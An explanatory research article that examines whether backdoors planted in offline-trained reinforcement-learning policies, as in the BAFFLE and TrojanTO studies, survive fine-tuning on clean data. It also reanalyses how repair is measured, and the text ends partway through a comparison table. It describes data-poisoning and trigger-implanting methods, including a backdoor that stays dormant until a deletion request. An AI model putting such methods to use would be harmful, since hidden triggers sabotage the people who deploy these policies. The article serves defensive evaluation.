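# Do backdoors in offline-trained policies survive fine-tuning on clean data?

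## Backdoored offline policies and how their repair is measured

Offline reinforcement learning uses only recorded data, such as logs of someone driving a car or running a robot, to train a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action from the current situation. Because people can train on datasets that others have published, an attacker can plant a backdoor by altering part of the data. The backdoored policy works normally until a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger, appears in its input, and then it performs badly. The obvious repair is to continue training the policy on clean data. Researchers who tried this report opposite results, perhaps partly because some measured how often the policy still took the attacker's chosen action and others measured how much reward it lost.

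### Learning from a fixed record

At each timestep $t$ a policy $\pi$ receives a state $s_t$ (a robot's joint angles and velocities, say, or a camera image) and picks an action $a_t$, such as a set of torques or a steering angle. The environment answers with a reward $r_t$, a number that scores the step, and moves to a new state. One run from start to finish is a trajectory or episode, and its rewards add up to the return. Training aims for the highest expected value of a discounted sum,

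$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In testing, researchers usually set $\gamma$ to 1 and simply add the rewards up.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy repeatedly acts, collects rewards and updates. In offline reinforcement learning, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the policy learns from a fixed dataset collected by another, possibly unknown, policy, and does not interact with the environment until training is over. This is useful when letting a half-trained policy act would be expensive or dangerous, as in driving a real car or choosing a patient's treatment.

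The same reason keeps the developer from trying the policy out and correcting what goes wrong. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as a lack of exploration, because the learner cannot visit new states or try new actions. An online learner that takes a bad action receives a low reward and takes that action less often. An offline learner has only the recorded rewards, so if an attacker has changed the data to give a bad action a high reward, no later experience corrects it. Developers may still run test episodes before deployment, but those episodes will not contain the trigger.

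### What different methods take from the data

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to reproduce the action recorded in the log for each state, without using the rewards.

Value-based and actor-critic methods do use the rewards. They estimate a function $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on, which obeys the recursion

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big],$$

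with $s'$ and $a'$ the next state and action. A value-based method picks the action with the highest estimate, while an actor-critic method trains a separate policy network (the actor) against the estimate (the critic). Both run into trouble with actions that the log does not contain, because the estimate there is a guess, often far too high, and the policy then chases the guess. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) deliberately keeps its value estimates low. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns its values only from actions that occur in the data, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls in-sample learning. TD3+BC takes an existing actor-critic algorithm, TD3, and, in the summary of *Efficient Robotic Manipulation Through Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning and Goal-Aware State Information* (2021), just adds a behaviour-cloning term to its policy update.

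Sequence models, of which the Decision Transformer is the best known, learn by imitation but let the user request a particular return. The model reads the last few states and actions together with the return-to-go, the sum of rewards still to come in that trajectory, and learns to reproduce the recorded action. At test time the user sets a target return, and the program subtracts each reward from it as it arrives. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTO*, describe such models as conditioned behaviour cloning, in which rewards are part of the input and the training loss measures only the distance between predicted and recorded actions.

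Training further on clean data involves different things for different algorithms. For behaviour cloning and the Decision Transformer, it means copying more good actions, whereas for CQL or TD3+BC it must also revise a value estimate learned from the attacker's rewards.

### The backdoor and the attempt to remove it

*BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, defines a backdoored policy as one that mimics a clean policy on inputs without the trigger and shifts towards a target behaviour on inputs with it. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, the study that first planted backdoors through offline datasets in this way, write the attacker's two aims as a single quantity to minimise:

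$$\min_\pi \; \sum_s \mathrm{Dist}\big[\pi(s),\, \pi_n(s)\big] \;+\; \sum_s \mathrm{Dist}\big[\pi(s+\delta),\, \pi_w(s)\big].$$

Here $\pi_n$ is a normal policy, $\pi_w$ is a weak policy that collects as little reward as it can, $\delta$ is the trigger, and Dist is a distance between two probability distributions over actions. The left-hand sum keeps the trained policy close to $\pi_n$ on ordinary states, so that it passes ordinary tests. The right-hand sum moves it towards $\pi_w$ when the trigger is present. The trigger can be small; for a driving task, Gong and colleagues used a white patch covering less than 1% of the camera image. They settled on a poisoning rate, the share of altered records in the dataset, of 10%.

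Dai and colleagues distinguish policy-level backdoors, which use whatever actions lower the return, from action-level backdoors, which make the policy output one particular action $a^\dagger$ whenever the trigger appears. For action-level backdoors, $a^\dagger$ replaces $\pi_w(s)$ in the formula. The appropriate measure depends on the type of backdoor.

A developer may distrust a policy because it came from a public repository, was trained on a downloaded dataset, or might have been altered by an employee with access to the weights. In clean fine-tuning, the developer continues the offline training using only trajectories from a trusted source, without knowing what the trigger looks like or whether there is one. This takes little compute and requires no theory of the attack. But the trusted trajectories contain states $s$ and never $s+\delta$, so training on them directly affects only the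 left-hand sum, which a good backdoor has already made small.

*UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of requests to delete records from a trained policy, calls retraining from scratch without those records the gold standard for removing their influence. For a backdoored policy, this requires the original dataset and a list of the poisoned records. Someone who downloaded a finished policy has neither, and someone who downloaded a poisoned dataset lacks the list. The trusted trajectories will not always be enough to train a new policy either. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned on ten, whereas the original training set for that task held a thousand. They also call retraining large sequence models prohibitively expensive. This is a weak objection for the models in their own experiments, which they trained on consumer graphics cards, but a stronger one for the much larger models they expect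 people to download and reuse.

### Measuring lost and recovered return

The clean return $R(\pi)$ is the average return over $n$ test episodes in which no trigger appears:

$$R(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t r^{(i)}_t .$$

Gong and colleagues use $n = 100$. The triggered return $R^\delta(\pi)$ is the same average with the trigger activated on a stated schedule. Measuring $R^\delta(\pi)$ requires knowing the trigger, so a developer can measure only $R(\pi)$. Every published figure for triggered behaviour therefore comes from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves, and a developer who fine-tunes a policy in practice cannot tell whether the backdoor is gone.

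A policy's return under the trigger depends heavily on when the trigger is shown, so the figure means little without that schedule. Gong and colleagues show the trigger either for one step at regular intervals or once for several steps in a row, and *CS-GBA* (2026) still tests with both patterns. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward, twenty triggered steps in a thousand cut the return of Gong and colleagues' poisoned policies by an average of 28.3% when spread out and 63.2% when consecutive.

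Returns also come in different units from task to task, and some are negative. The usual remedy is min-max normalisation,

$$\hat R(\pi) = \frac{R(\pi) - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}},$$

in which Gong and colleagues take $R_{\max}$ from the best policy trained on clean data and $R_{\min}$ from the weak policy. For Hopper these are 3559 and 252. They then report the relative change in $\hat R$ between the clean and the triggered condition. A line of algebra shows that $R_{\max}$ drops out:

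$$\frac{\hat R^\delta - \hat R}{\hat R} = \frac{R^\delta - R}{R - R_{\min}} .$$

The percentage drop therefore depends heavily on how far the policy scored above the floor without the trigger. One poisoned policy on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, scored −300 without the trigger and −320 with it. Because the floor was −374, this 20-point loss counted as a 27% drop, although the best and worst policies on the task are 5080 points apart.

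Wang and colleagues leave out the floor and report two simpler quantities, the relative drop $(R - R^\delta)/|R|$ and the absolute drop $R - R^\delta$. They warn that the clean return in the denominator can change between the two measurements, so a change in the relative drop does not show which of the two returns changed. They therefore report all the underlying returns. The same warning applies directly to fine-tuning.

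For repair, the question is how much of the damage fine-tuning undoes. Marking the values before and after it, the share of loss recovered is

$$\rho = \frac{R^\delta_{\text{after}} - R^\delta_{\text{before}}}{R_{\text{before}} - R^\delta_{\text{before}}} .$$

A $\rho$ of 0 means the triggered return has not changed, and 1 means it has risen to the original clean return. Because $\rho$ is a ratio of differences, it is the same for raw and min-max normalised returns, which helps when comparing papers that report different ones. Even a perfect repair may leave $\rho$ slightly below 1, because a trigger disturbs the input of any policy. When Gong and colleagues showed the trigger every twenty steps, policies trained without poisoned data lost an average of 3.3% of their return, compared with 27.4% for poisoned policies.

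### Measuring the attacker's action

An action-level backdoor has a definite target, so one can count hits. Dai and colleagues show the trigger at a single step in each of $N = 100$ episodes and define the attack success rate as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big(\big|\pi(s_k+\delta)_j - a^\dagger_j\big| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } j\Big),$$

where $s_k$ stands for the model's input at the triggered step of episode $k$, $j$ runs over the components of the action (three torques for Hopper, six for Half-Cheetah), and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. All components have to land within the tolerance $\varepsilon$ at once. If five torques match and the sixth misses by slightly more than $\varepsilon$, the trial counts as a failed attack, exactly as if the policy had ignored the trigger.

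Their companion measure, benign task performance, checks that the backdoor has not spoiled the policy's ordinary work. It divides the backdoored policy's return $G_k$ in each clean test episode by that of the unpoisoned policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{BTP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{G_k(\pi)}{G_k(\pi_0)} .$$

A BTP near 1 means that the policy's performance in ordinary use does not reveal the backdoor. The appendix to *TrojanTO* caps the ratio at 1, although a few entries in the results exceed that, including one of 1.199. With this cap, BTP can show damage from fine-tuning but not improvement beyond the unpoisoned policy. Because BTP averages over clean episodes only, it provides no information about the backdoor.

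### Why one number will not do

In a hypothetical example, a backdoored policy earns a return of 3000 without the trigger and 1000 with it, and takes the attacker's chosen action in 95% of triggered trials. Two developers fine-tune copies of the policy on different data.

| Invented example | ASR | Clean return | Triggered return | Relative drop | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
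| Before fine-tuning | 95% | 3000 | 1000 | 67% | – |
| Copy A, after | 2% | 2950 | 1200 | 59% | 10% |
| Copy B, after | 2% | 1000 | 1000 | 0% | 0% |

Copy A counts as repaired by attack success rate, but nine tenths of the loss in triggered return remains. This happens because the action has moved just outside the tolerance around $a^\dagger$, and the robot still falls over. The opposite can also happen, when a trigger shown for one step at a harmless moment produces the target action every time but barely reduces reward.

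Copy B's clean and triggered returns are now equal, so its relative drop is zero, but only because fine-tuning ruined the policy. Real policies can also have a low clean return that the trigger hardly reduces. Gong and colleagues trained one on Hopper, using an offline version of the soft actor-critic algorithm, that scored 496 without the trigger and 497 with twenty triggered steps in a row, while the best clean policy scored 3559. The share of loss recovered is less easily distorted in this way because its denominator is measured before fine-tuning, but it should also be reported with the clean return.

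Clean return can fall after fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. The trusted trajectories may come from a worse driver, or there may be so few that the policy overfits to them, and either would also hurt a policy that never had a backdoor. A matched control, which is an unpoisoned policy fine-tuned in the same way on the same data, tests for this. If the control loses as much clean return as the backdoored policy, the loss comes from fine-tuning on that data, not from the backdoor.

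## The BAFFLE test on nine offline algorithms

In *BAFFLE*, Gong and colleagues also tried to remove their backdoors by clean fine-tuning, and concluded that this "cannot remove backdoors". Their evidence is four average changes in triggered return. The largest is a rise of 8.1%, which is more than a quarter of the roughly 28% rise that would have undone all of the trigger's damage on that task.

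### The attack and the policies it produced

The attacker in this study can alter a dataset before others download it, but has no access to the environment or to the training run. The attacker trains a weak policy on the dataset, then replaces 10% of the records. In each replacement, the state contains the trigger, the action is the one the weak policy chose, and the reward is high. A value-based method trained on these records learns a high value for the bad action whenever the trigger is present, while behaviour cloning ignores the reward and copies the action.

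Gong and colleagues did this to four datasets from D4RL, a widely used public collection for offline reinforcement learning. Three record the simulated robots Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D, the last of which has two legs and has to walk forward. The fourth, Carla-Lane, comes from a driving simulator in which a car has to stay in its lane, and the policy sees a 48-by-48-pixel camera image. The trigger is a fixed set of values in three velocity readings for the robots and the white patch in the corner of the image for the car.

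They then trained nine algorithms on each poisoned dataset, which gave 36 backdoored policies. Five of the algorithms are behaviour cloning, CQL, IQL, TD3+BC and an offline version of soft actor-critic (SAC-off). The other four, BCQ, BEAR, PLAS and AWAC, keep the learned policy close to the recorded actions in different ways. Poisoning lowered clean return by only 3.4% on average, so ordinary testing would have given a developer little reason to suspect a backdoor.

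### What the fine-tuning consisted of

Gong and colleagues used the original records that the attacker had replaced, a tenth of each dataset, as their clean data. The policies had not seen these records, which numbered about 200,000 for Hopper, 100,000 each for Half-Cheetah and Walker2D, and 10,000 for Carla-Lane.

This choice gives fine-tuning a better chance of removing the backdoor. The clean records come from the same source as the rest of the training data, match the poisoned records in number, and include the ordinary version of every state in which the attacker planted a bad action. A developer who collects trusted trajectories separately will rarely get such a close match. However, no state in the clean records contains the trigger.

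Fine-tuning ran for 50,000 "epochs", a tenth of the original training, with all other settings unchanged. An epoch normally means one pass through the whole dataset, but here it almost certainly means a single update step, because the original training length matches the 500,000 steps that Wang and colleagues use for comparable policies. If each step used 256 records, a common batch size, 50,000 steps would go through the Hopper data 64 times and the Carla-Lane data 1,280 times. The policies therefore had plenty of exposure to the clean records, although they received far fewer updates than during the training that created the backdoor.

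Gong and colleagues showed the trigger for one step in every 20, both before and after fine-tuning. The paper's headline losses of 63.2%, 53.9%, 64.7% and 47.4% come from a harsher schedule, with 20 triggered steps in a row. With one triggered step in every 20, the average losses were 39.2% on Hopper, 23.4% on Half-Cheetah, 29.9% on Walker2D and 17.2% on Carla-Lane. The 8.1% rise on Half-Cheetah and the 53.9% loss in the abstract therefore come from different schedules.

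### The results as shares of the loss

After fine-tuning, triggered performance had changed by +3.4% on Hopper, +8.1% on Half-Cheetah, −0.9% on Walker2D and +1.2% on Carla-Lane. To see what these percentages are percentages of, it helps to work through one case of the normalisation. The behaviour-cloning policy on Hopper scored 3544 without the trigger and 911 with it. With the best clean policy at 3559 and the weak policy at 252, the normalised returns are

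$$\frac{3544-252}{3559-252} = 0.995, \qquad \frac{911-252}{3559-252} = 0.199,$$

and the relative change from the first to the second is −80.0%, the figure in the paper.

For fine-tuning, the natural reading is that the same formula compares the triggered return after fine-tuning with the triggered return before it. The reported change $p$ is then

$$p = \frac{R^\delta_{\text{after}} - R^\delta_{\text{before}}}{R^\delta_{\text{before}} - R_{\min}},$$

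which divides the gain by what the triggered policy was still earning above the floor. The share of loss recovered divides the same gain by what the trigger had taken away. One converts into the other as

$$\rho = p \cdot \frac{R^\delta_{\text{before}} - R_{\min}}{R_{\text{before}} - R^\delta_{\text{before}}} .$$

On Half-Cheetah, the nine policies averaged 3847 without the trigger and 2934 with it, a loss of 913 points. The triggered average was still 3308 points above the floor of −374. Fine-tuning recovered 268 points, which is 8.1% of that 3308 and 29% of the loss.

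| Task | Clean return before | Triggered return before | Floor | Change that would mean full recovery | Reported change | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2796 | 1703 | 252 | +75% | +3.4% | 5% |
| Half-Cheetah | 3847 | 2934 | −374 | +28% | +8.1% | 29% |
| Walker2D | 2172 | 1522 | 137 | +47% | −0.9% | −2% |
| Carla-Lane | 167 | 128 | −143 | +14% | +1.2% | 8% |

The last column and the full-recovery values are calculated from the published averages, and Gong and colleagues report neither. The calculation assumes that each percentage refers to the average normalised triggered return before fine-tuning. The published average for the nine Walker2D policies under the trigger is 1522, but the correct figure is 1613. The Walker2D share is −2% with either number.

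The trigger on this schedule also reduces the performance of unpoisoned policies by 3.3%, compared with 27.4% for poisoned ones, so even a perfect repair could recover only about 88% of the loss. Unpoisoned policies lost less on Carla-Lane (1.3%) than on the robots (4.0%). This effect explains only a small part of the poisoned policies' losses, and accounting for it hardly changes the results for Hopper and Walker2D, where the backdoors still did nearly all of their original damage after fine-tuning. But with this adjustment, fine-tuning recovered about a third of the recoverable loss on Half-Cheetah, which is hard to reconcile with an unqualified claim that fine-tuning on clean data does not work.

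### How far to trust the Half-Cheetah figure

The percentages could instead be percentage-point changes in the loss. In another experiment, Gong and colleagues added random noise to the trigger, found that the average loss went from 31.0% to 30.4%, and called this a performance increase of 0.6%. If the fine-tuning results use the same convention, and clean return didn't change, the share of the loss recovered is the reported change divided by the original loss, which gives 9% on Hopper, 35% on Half-Cheetah, −3% on Walker2D and 7% on Carla-Lane. Hopper and Carla-Lane swap ranks under this reading, but Half-Cheetah still recovers the most by a wide margin.

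A more serious ambiguity is how the paper averages its fine-tuning figures. Its average losses are means of nine percentages, one for each policy. For Hopper this gives 39.2%, whereas the average return falls by 43.0%. If the fine-tuning figures are also means of nine percentages, a policy with a return near zero can dominate them, because even a small gain is a large percentage of that return.

Half-Cheetah has such a policy. The one trained with SAC-off scored −300 without the trigger and −318 with it, 56 points above the floor. If fine-tuning had raised its triggered return by 41 points, less than 1% of the distance between the worst and the best policy, that would count as a 73% rise and add 8.1% to the average over nine policies. The whole Half-Cheetah result could therefore come from one policy that never learned to run, while the eight working policies kept their backdoors intact.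 There is no evidence that this happened, but the published average doesn't rule it out.

Chance alone is a less likely explanation. In the noisy-trigger experiment, the averages moved by less than 2 percentage points on each of the three robot tasks, although one policy, trained with IQL on Walker2D, moved by 18.8 points. This gives a rough idea of how much the averages vary without any attempt at repair. By that measure, the changes on Walker2D and Carla-Lane are indistinguishable from zero and the one on Hopper is barely larger, but the 8.1% change on Half-Cheetah is well outside the range.

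After reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy complained that the paper lacked an evaluation against state-of-the-art defences, Gong and colleagues tried a second repair, using a defence that other researchers had designed for backdoored reinforcement-learning policies. This time they broke the results down by policy, reporting triggered returns before and after the defence for eight of the nine algorithms. The same arithmetic gives recovered shares of 16% on Hopper, 21% on Half-Cheetah, 12% on Walker2D and 60% on Carla-Lane.

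They describe this defence as mitigating the backdoors without eliminating them. By that standard, fine-tuning also mitigated the backdoors on Half-Cheetah, if the 29% is real. The printed returns show that the gains were uneven. The return of one Half-Cheetah policy, trained with BEAR, rose from 3090 to 4021. That accounts for 931 of the 1519 points that the eight policies gained between them, while the behaviour-cloning policy got worse.

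### What the design leaves open

Gong and colleagues tested one amount of clean data and one length of fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether Half-Cheetah would have kept improving with more steps, or whether Hopper would have stayed flat however long they trained. The amount of clean data alone probably doesn't determine whether a backdoor survives, since Dai and colleagues repaired a Decision Transformer with ten clean trajectories.

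The averages also include many policies that were poor before fine-tuning. On Carla-Lane, five of the nine scored below 50 without the trigger, while the best clean policy scored 430. The trigger lowered the nine policies' scores by an average of 39 points, and fine-tuning recovered 8% of that, or about 3 points. The drop was small partly because Carla-Lane episodes are short. Clean policies drove for about 200 steps on average, so a trigger shown every 20 steps appears about ten times, compared with fifty times in a full robot episode of 1,000 steps. A test of repair would be better if it left out policies that cannot do the task and used a schedule on which the trigger does serious damage.

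A bigger problem is that the text doesn't report clean returns, meaning returns without the trigger, after fine-tuning. Because 19 out of 20 steps on this schedule are ordinary ones, the triggered return can rise just because the policy has become better at running or at regaining its balance after a bad step, even if it still takes the bad action every time the trigger appears. Fine-tuning could also weaken the backdoor but damage ordinary behaviour by a similar amount, leaving the triggered return almost unchanged. Clean returns after fine-tuning, together with a matched control, would distinguish these cases.

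The text also gives the results only by task, averaged over the nine algorithms. Some of these algorithms have a value estimate to revise and others do not, so readers cannot tell from the averages whether this difference affects how hard the backdoor is to remove.

Even so, the test is evidence against relying on plain fine-tuning as a repair. On Hopper and Walker2D, fine-tuning on a large, well-matched set of clean records barely changed the average triggered return, and the change is small however the ambiguous percentages are read. With these datasets, this trigger and this amount of training, a developer who relied on fine-tuning alone would usually have deployed a policy that still failed under the trigger.

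### Whether later work has repeated it

Two 2026 attack papers build on this study and re-run its attack, but neither repeats the fine-tuning test. Their re-runs are still relevant to that test because they show how much the strength of the original backdoor varies between laboratories.

For *CS-GBA*, a technical report of January 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University poisoned the same Half-Cheetah and Walker2D datasets at the same 10% rate and trained CQL, IQL and BCQ on them. Clean returns on Half-Cheetah were close to the original ones. With 20 triggered steps in a row, the three new policies lost between 107 and 119 points, compared with between 2,600 and 3,000 for the three original policies. The results were much closer on the schedule used in the fine-tuning test, where the new policies lost about 69% as much as the originals on Half-Cheetah and about 60% as much on Walker2D.

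In September 2026, Wang and colleagues re-ran the attack with TD3+BC, BCQ and IQL on Hopper and Walker2D, using a trigger that covers six velocity readings instead of three. With ten triggered steps in a row, the relative drop in return, measured without a floor, averaged 16.0%. The original results for those six policies average 44% when converted to the same measure. The results differ most for IQL on Hopper, where the original policy's return fell from 3570 to 706 and the new policy's return did not fall.

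Some of this may be due to the different trigger or software. Either way, the loss that fine-tuning is meant to reverse depends heavily on training details that no one has identified. Gong and colleagues average over 100 test episodes, which reduces the effect of randomness in the environment but doesn't account for differences between training runs. A convincing replication would require training several backdoored policies for each algorithm before fine-tuning any of them.

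A new fine-tuning test would also need a trigger schedule that lowers the return enough for recovery to be measurable. *CS-GBA* introduces an attack that needs only 5% of the data, and on Walker2D with CQL it cuts the return from 3430 to 452 when the trigger appears every 10 steps. When the trigger appears every 20 steps, as in the fine-tuning test, the return is still 3166. That would leave only 264 points to recover, so ordinary variation between evaluations could be mistaken for a large success or failure.

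*CS-GBA* re-ran the original attack on Hopper with a lower-quality dataset than the original study used. With CQL, the attack reduced the clean return to 951, compared with about 2,000 for an unpoisoned policy. Training such a policy further on clean data might well raise its return both with and without the trigger. Someone who looked only at triggered return would mistake this for removal of the backdoor, although most of the improvement would come from undoing the damage that poisoning did to the policy's general performance.

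### A backdoor that stays dormant until a deletion

Testing a policy only once can also be misleading. In *UBA-ORL*, an attack by Wang and colleagues, the backdoor is weak when training ends and becomes strong when the developer later deletes part of the data.

The attacker contributes two batches of trajectories to a shared dataset. One pairs the trigger with bad actions and the other pairs it with the good actions from the original recording, so they offset each other and the trigger has little effect. Later the attacker asks the provider to delete the second batch, as someone withdrawing personal data might. The provider either retrains without that batch or applies an unlearning procedure, which edits the trained policy so that it behaves as if the deleted data had never been there. That leaves only the batch that teaches the policy to take bad actions when the trigger appears.

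In six combinations of task and algorithm, ten consecutive triggered steps cut the return by an average of 10.1% before the deletion and 33.5% after it. The effect was clearest for TD3+BC on Hopper, where the return without the trigger barely changed, from 3646 to 3637, but the loss under the trigger grew from 173 points to 934. When Wang and colleagues instead deleted an equal number of ordinary trajectories, the loss was 244 points, so the effect depends on which trajectories are deleted.

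The other cases show the effect less clearly. With IQL on Hopper, the trigger already reduced the return by 26.0% before any deletion, so that backdoor was hardly dormant. With BCQ on Walker2D, the triggered return barely changed, from 1822 before deletion to 1777 after. The measured loss grew mainly because the return without the trigger rose from 1716 to 2654. The attack also needs a provider that tracks which batch each trajectory came from and will delete one of a contributor's batches while keeping another.

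Where those conditions hold, a test before the deletion is weak evidence of how the policy will behave afterwards. Even a tester who knew the trigger would have seen the TD3+BC policy on Hopper lose less than 5% of its return and might have passed it. Earlier fine-tuning offers no protection if the provider retrains from scratch, because retraining discards the fine-tuned weights and the dataset still contains the poisoned batch. If the provider edits the existing policy instead, some of the fine-tuning might survive, but Wang and colleagues did not test editing on a fine-tuned policy. They tried one such editing procedure on three policies that had received no clean fine-tuning, and it produced between 69% and 91% of the effect of full retraining.

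One suggestion is for providers to audit a policy's response to triggers immediately before and after each deletion. A provider who does not know the trigger would first have to find one to test with, which is harder.

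## A backdoored Decision Transformer that ten clean trajectories repaired

Clean fine-tuning worked much better against TrojanTO, a backdoor attack that Dai and colleagues designed for Decision Transformers and similar sequence models. On Half-Cheetah, fine-tuning on ten clean trajectories cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 4% and left clean return at about 92% of an unpoisoned model's. Those trajectories contain about 10,000 steps, a tenth of what Gong and colleagues used on the same task with much less success. However, the fine-tuned model's actions under the trigger stayed close to the attacker's target action, which ASR does not measure.

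### An attack on a finished model

In BAFFLE, the attacker alters a dataset that somebody else then trains on. The TrojanTO attacker instead takes a model that somebody else has trained on clean data, trains it a little further and passes it on. This attacker also wants the trigger $\delta$ to produce one exact action $a^\dagger$, such as the maximum value for all six of Half-Cheetah's torques.

The extra training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

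$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \pi(\tau+\delta) - a^\dagger\rVert^2\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \pi(\tau) - a\rVert^2\big].$$

Here $\tau$ is a stretch of a recorded trajectory, $a$ is the action recorded there, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Minimizing the first error trains the model to take the triggered action, and minimizing the second preserves its ordinary behaviour. Clean fine-tuning amounts to the same training with $\lambda$ set to 0, so it no longer reinforces the triggered action.

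Ten trajectories are enough for the attack. Dai and colleagues describe this as 0.3% of the data because their six datasets contain 3,318 trajectories on average, but it is 1% of the Half-Cheetah dataset, which has only 1,000. Neither figure is directly comparable to BAFFLE's 10%, because a BAFFLE policy trains on nine ordinary records for every poisoned one, whereas the TrojanTO attacker controls all of the extra training and can include triggered copies throughout it. The attacker doesn't need the original dataset, since the ten trajectories could come from a few routine test runs of the model.

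### Why altered rewards hardly matter

Written out, a Decision Transformer's prediction of the recorded action $a_t$ is

$$\hat a_t = \pi\big(\hat R_{t-K+1},\, s_{t-K+1},\, a_{t-K+1},\, \ldots,\, \hat R_t,\, s_t\big), \qquad \hat R_t = \sum_{u \ge t} r_u,$$

where $K$ is the number of steps the model reads (20 in these experiments) and $\hat R_t$ is the return-to-go. Rewards enter only as inputs, so no part of the training prefers an action because it earned more.

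If an attacker raises one recorded reward by 3, CQL's estimated value for that action in that state goes up, and the policy may become more likely to choose it. In a Decision Transformer, the return-to-go rises by 3 at that step and every earlier one, a small change on a task where a good episode earns about 5,000. The action the model is trained to reproduce stays the same. If the state contains the trigger and the recorded action is $a^\dagger$, the model can learn to associate the trigger with $a^\dagger$ whatever the reward.

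Dai and colleagues tested this on Hopper by replacing the rewards in the poisoned data with various preset values. ASR and clean performance changed in much the same way during training, whichever values they used. They conclude that earlier attacks, which rely on manipulating rewards, are largely ineffective against sequence models.

Their results support that conclusion only on some tasks. When they poisoned 10% of the trajectories as BAFFLE does, the Decision Transformer produced the target action in 9% of triggered trials on Half-Cheetah, none on Walker2D and 62% on Hopper. Poisoning 30% of the trajectories raised the Hopper figure to 91%. So changing the rewards adds little, but poisoning the dataset can still work, because the model copies the actions. Another table in the paper gives an ASR of 93% for what seems to be the same Half-Cheetah experiment, apparently because its columns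 for ASR and benign task performance (BTP) are swapped.

### The fine-tuning test

Dai and colleagues tested repair in an appendix to the revised version of their paper, which the International Conference on Learning Representations accepted for 2026. The first version, from June 2025, has no such test. They fine-tuned a backdoored Decision Transformer on ten clean Half-Cheetah trajectories for up to 10,000 steps, a tenth of the model's original training. The run ended with ASR close to zero, at 0.040, and BTP still high, at 0.917. Two other repairs in the same appendix, pruning parts of the network and projecting inputs towards normal states, either left the backdoor working or ruined the return.

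The attack works most reliably on this task. In the main experiments, the Decision Transformer produced the target action in every triggered Half-Cheetah trial, for each of three target actions. With the easiest of these targets, it still did so when Dai and colleagues randomly varied the trigger's values by up to 10%. A weak initial backdoor is therefore unlikely to explain the low ASR after fine-tuning.

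Clean return probably fell during fine-tuning. Unpoisoned Decision Transformers scored 4,994 on average on this task, so a BTP of 0.917 corresponds to a return of about 4,580. The backdoored models averaged a BTP of 0.982, or about 4,900, before fine-tuning. The roughly 320-point drop may have little to do with the backdoor. If the fine-tuning kept the original batch size of 64 sequences, the model went over each of the 10,000 recorded steps about 1,280 times and may have overfitted to them. BTP cannot show the cause of the drop without a matched control.

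The evidence comes from one run on Half-Cheetah, with one random seed and one target action. The paper's main results average over three seeds and three target actions, and the choice of target can matter a lot. On Hopper, the backdoored Decision Transformer produced the target action in every triggered trial when the target was to set every torque to 1, but in only 2% and 7% of triggered trials with the other two targets. If removal varies as much as implantation does, this one run is weak evidence about other cases.

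### Near misses count as failed attacks

Dai and colleagues qualify their result by noting that the model's outputs under the trigger stay close to the target action after fine-tuning. An output counts as a hit only if every torque is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$ of its target, so a small drift can turn hits into misses. In the invented example below, the target is 1 for all six torques and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

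| Invented example | Six torques | Average distance from target | Counts as a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | −0.40, 0.30, 0.80, −0.60, 0.10, −0.20 | 1.000 | No |
| Trigger, before fine-tuning | 0.99, 0.98, 1.00, 0.97, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.015 | Yes |
| Trigger, after fine-tuning | 0.88, 0.95, 0.99, 0.85, 0.93, 0.94 | 0.077 | No |

After fine-tuning, the first torque is 0.12 from the target and the fourth is 0.15, so the trial counts as a failed attack. If all 100 trials are like this, the attack success rate falls from 100% to 0%. But the trigger still moves the action 92% of the way from normal to the target, compared with 98.5% before, and the triggered robot would probably behave much as it did before the repair.

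This is more likely when an action has many components. If each of Half-Cheetah's six torques landed within the tolerance independently with probability $p$, the ASR would be $p^6$. An ASR of 0.04 would then correspond to a $p$ of about 0.58, so each torque would still hit its target in more than half of the trials. Real torques don't vary independently, so the true rate could be higher or lower, but a policy can still respond strongly to the trigger when its ASR is near zero.

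One of the target actions in the paper's main results starts at 0 and increases by 0.1 with each component. On a task in which a simulated hand turns a pen, actions have 24 components, so the target's last component would be 2.3, above the maximum of 1. With this target on this task, every attack on every model had an ASR of exactly 0, probably because no model could output the target, however strongly it responded to the trigger.

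A forum post about language models, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, similarly argues that a low attack success rate shows that a model has stopped giving one particular output, but not that it now gives a useful one. For a robot, it would help to report the average distance between the triggered action and $a^\dagger$ alongside the triggered return. Comparing that distance with the one measured when no trigger appears would show how much of the backdoor response has survived.

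Dai and colleagues measured triggered return in a separate experiment on backdoored models that had not been repaired. Without the trigger, the models earned 0.866 of an unpoisoned model's return. That fraction fell to 0.273 when the trigger appeared every 20 steps, to 0.766 when it appeared for five steps in a row, and to 0.018 when it appeared for ten in a row. A model can therefore take the attacker's action several times with little loss of return, but lose almost all of its return when the trigger lasts slightly longer. ASR would be the same in both cases because it tests a single triggered step per episode.

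### Comparing the two Half-Cheetah results

Both tests used Half-Cheetah recordings of a moderately good policy, from the same public collection. Almost everything else was different.

| | BAFFLE | TrojanTO |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | Before training | After training |
| Poisoned data | 10% of the dataset | Triggered copies of ten trajectories |
| Policies tested | Nine algorithms, averaged | One Decision Transformer |
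| Attacker's aim | Low return | One exact action |
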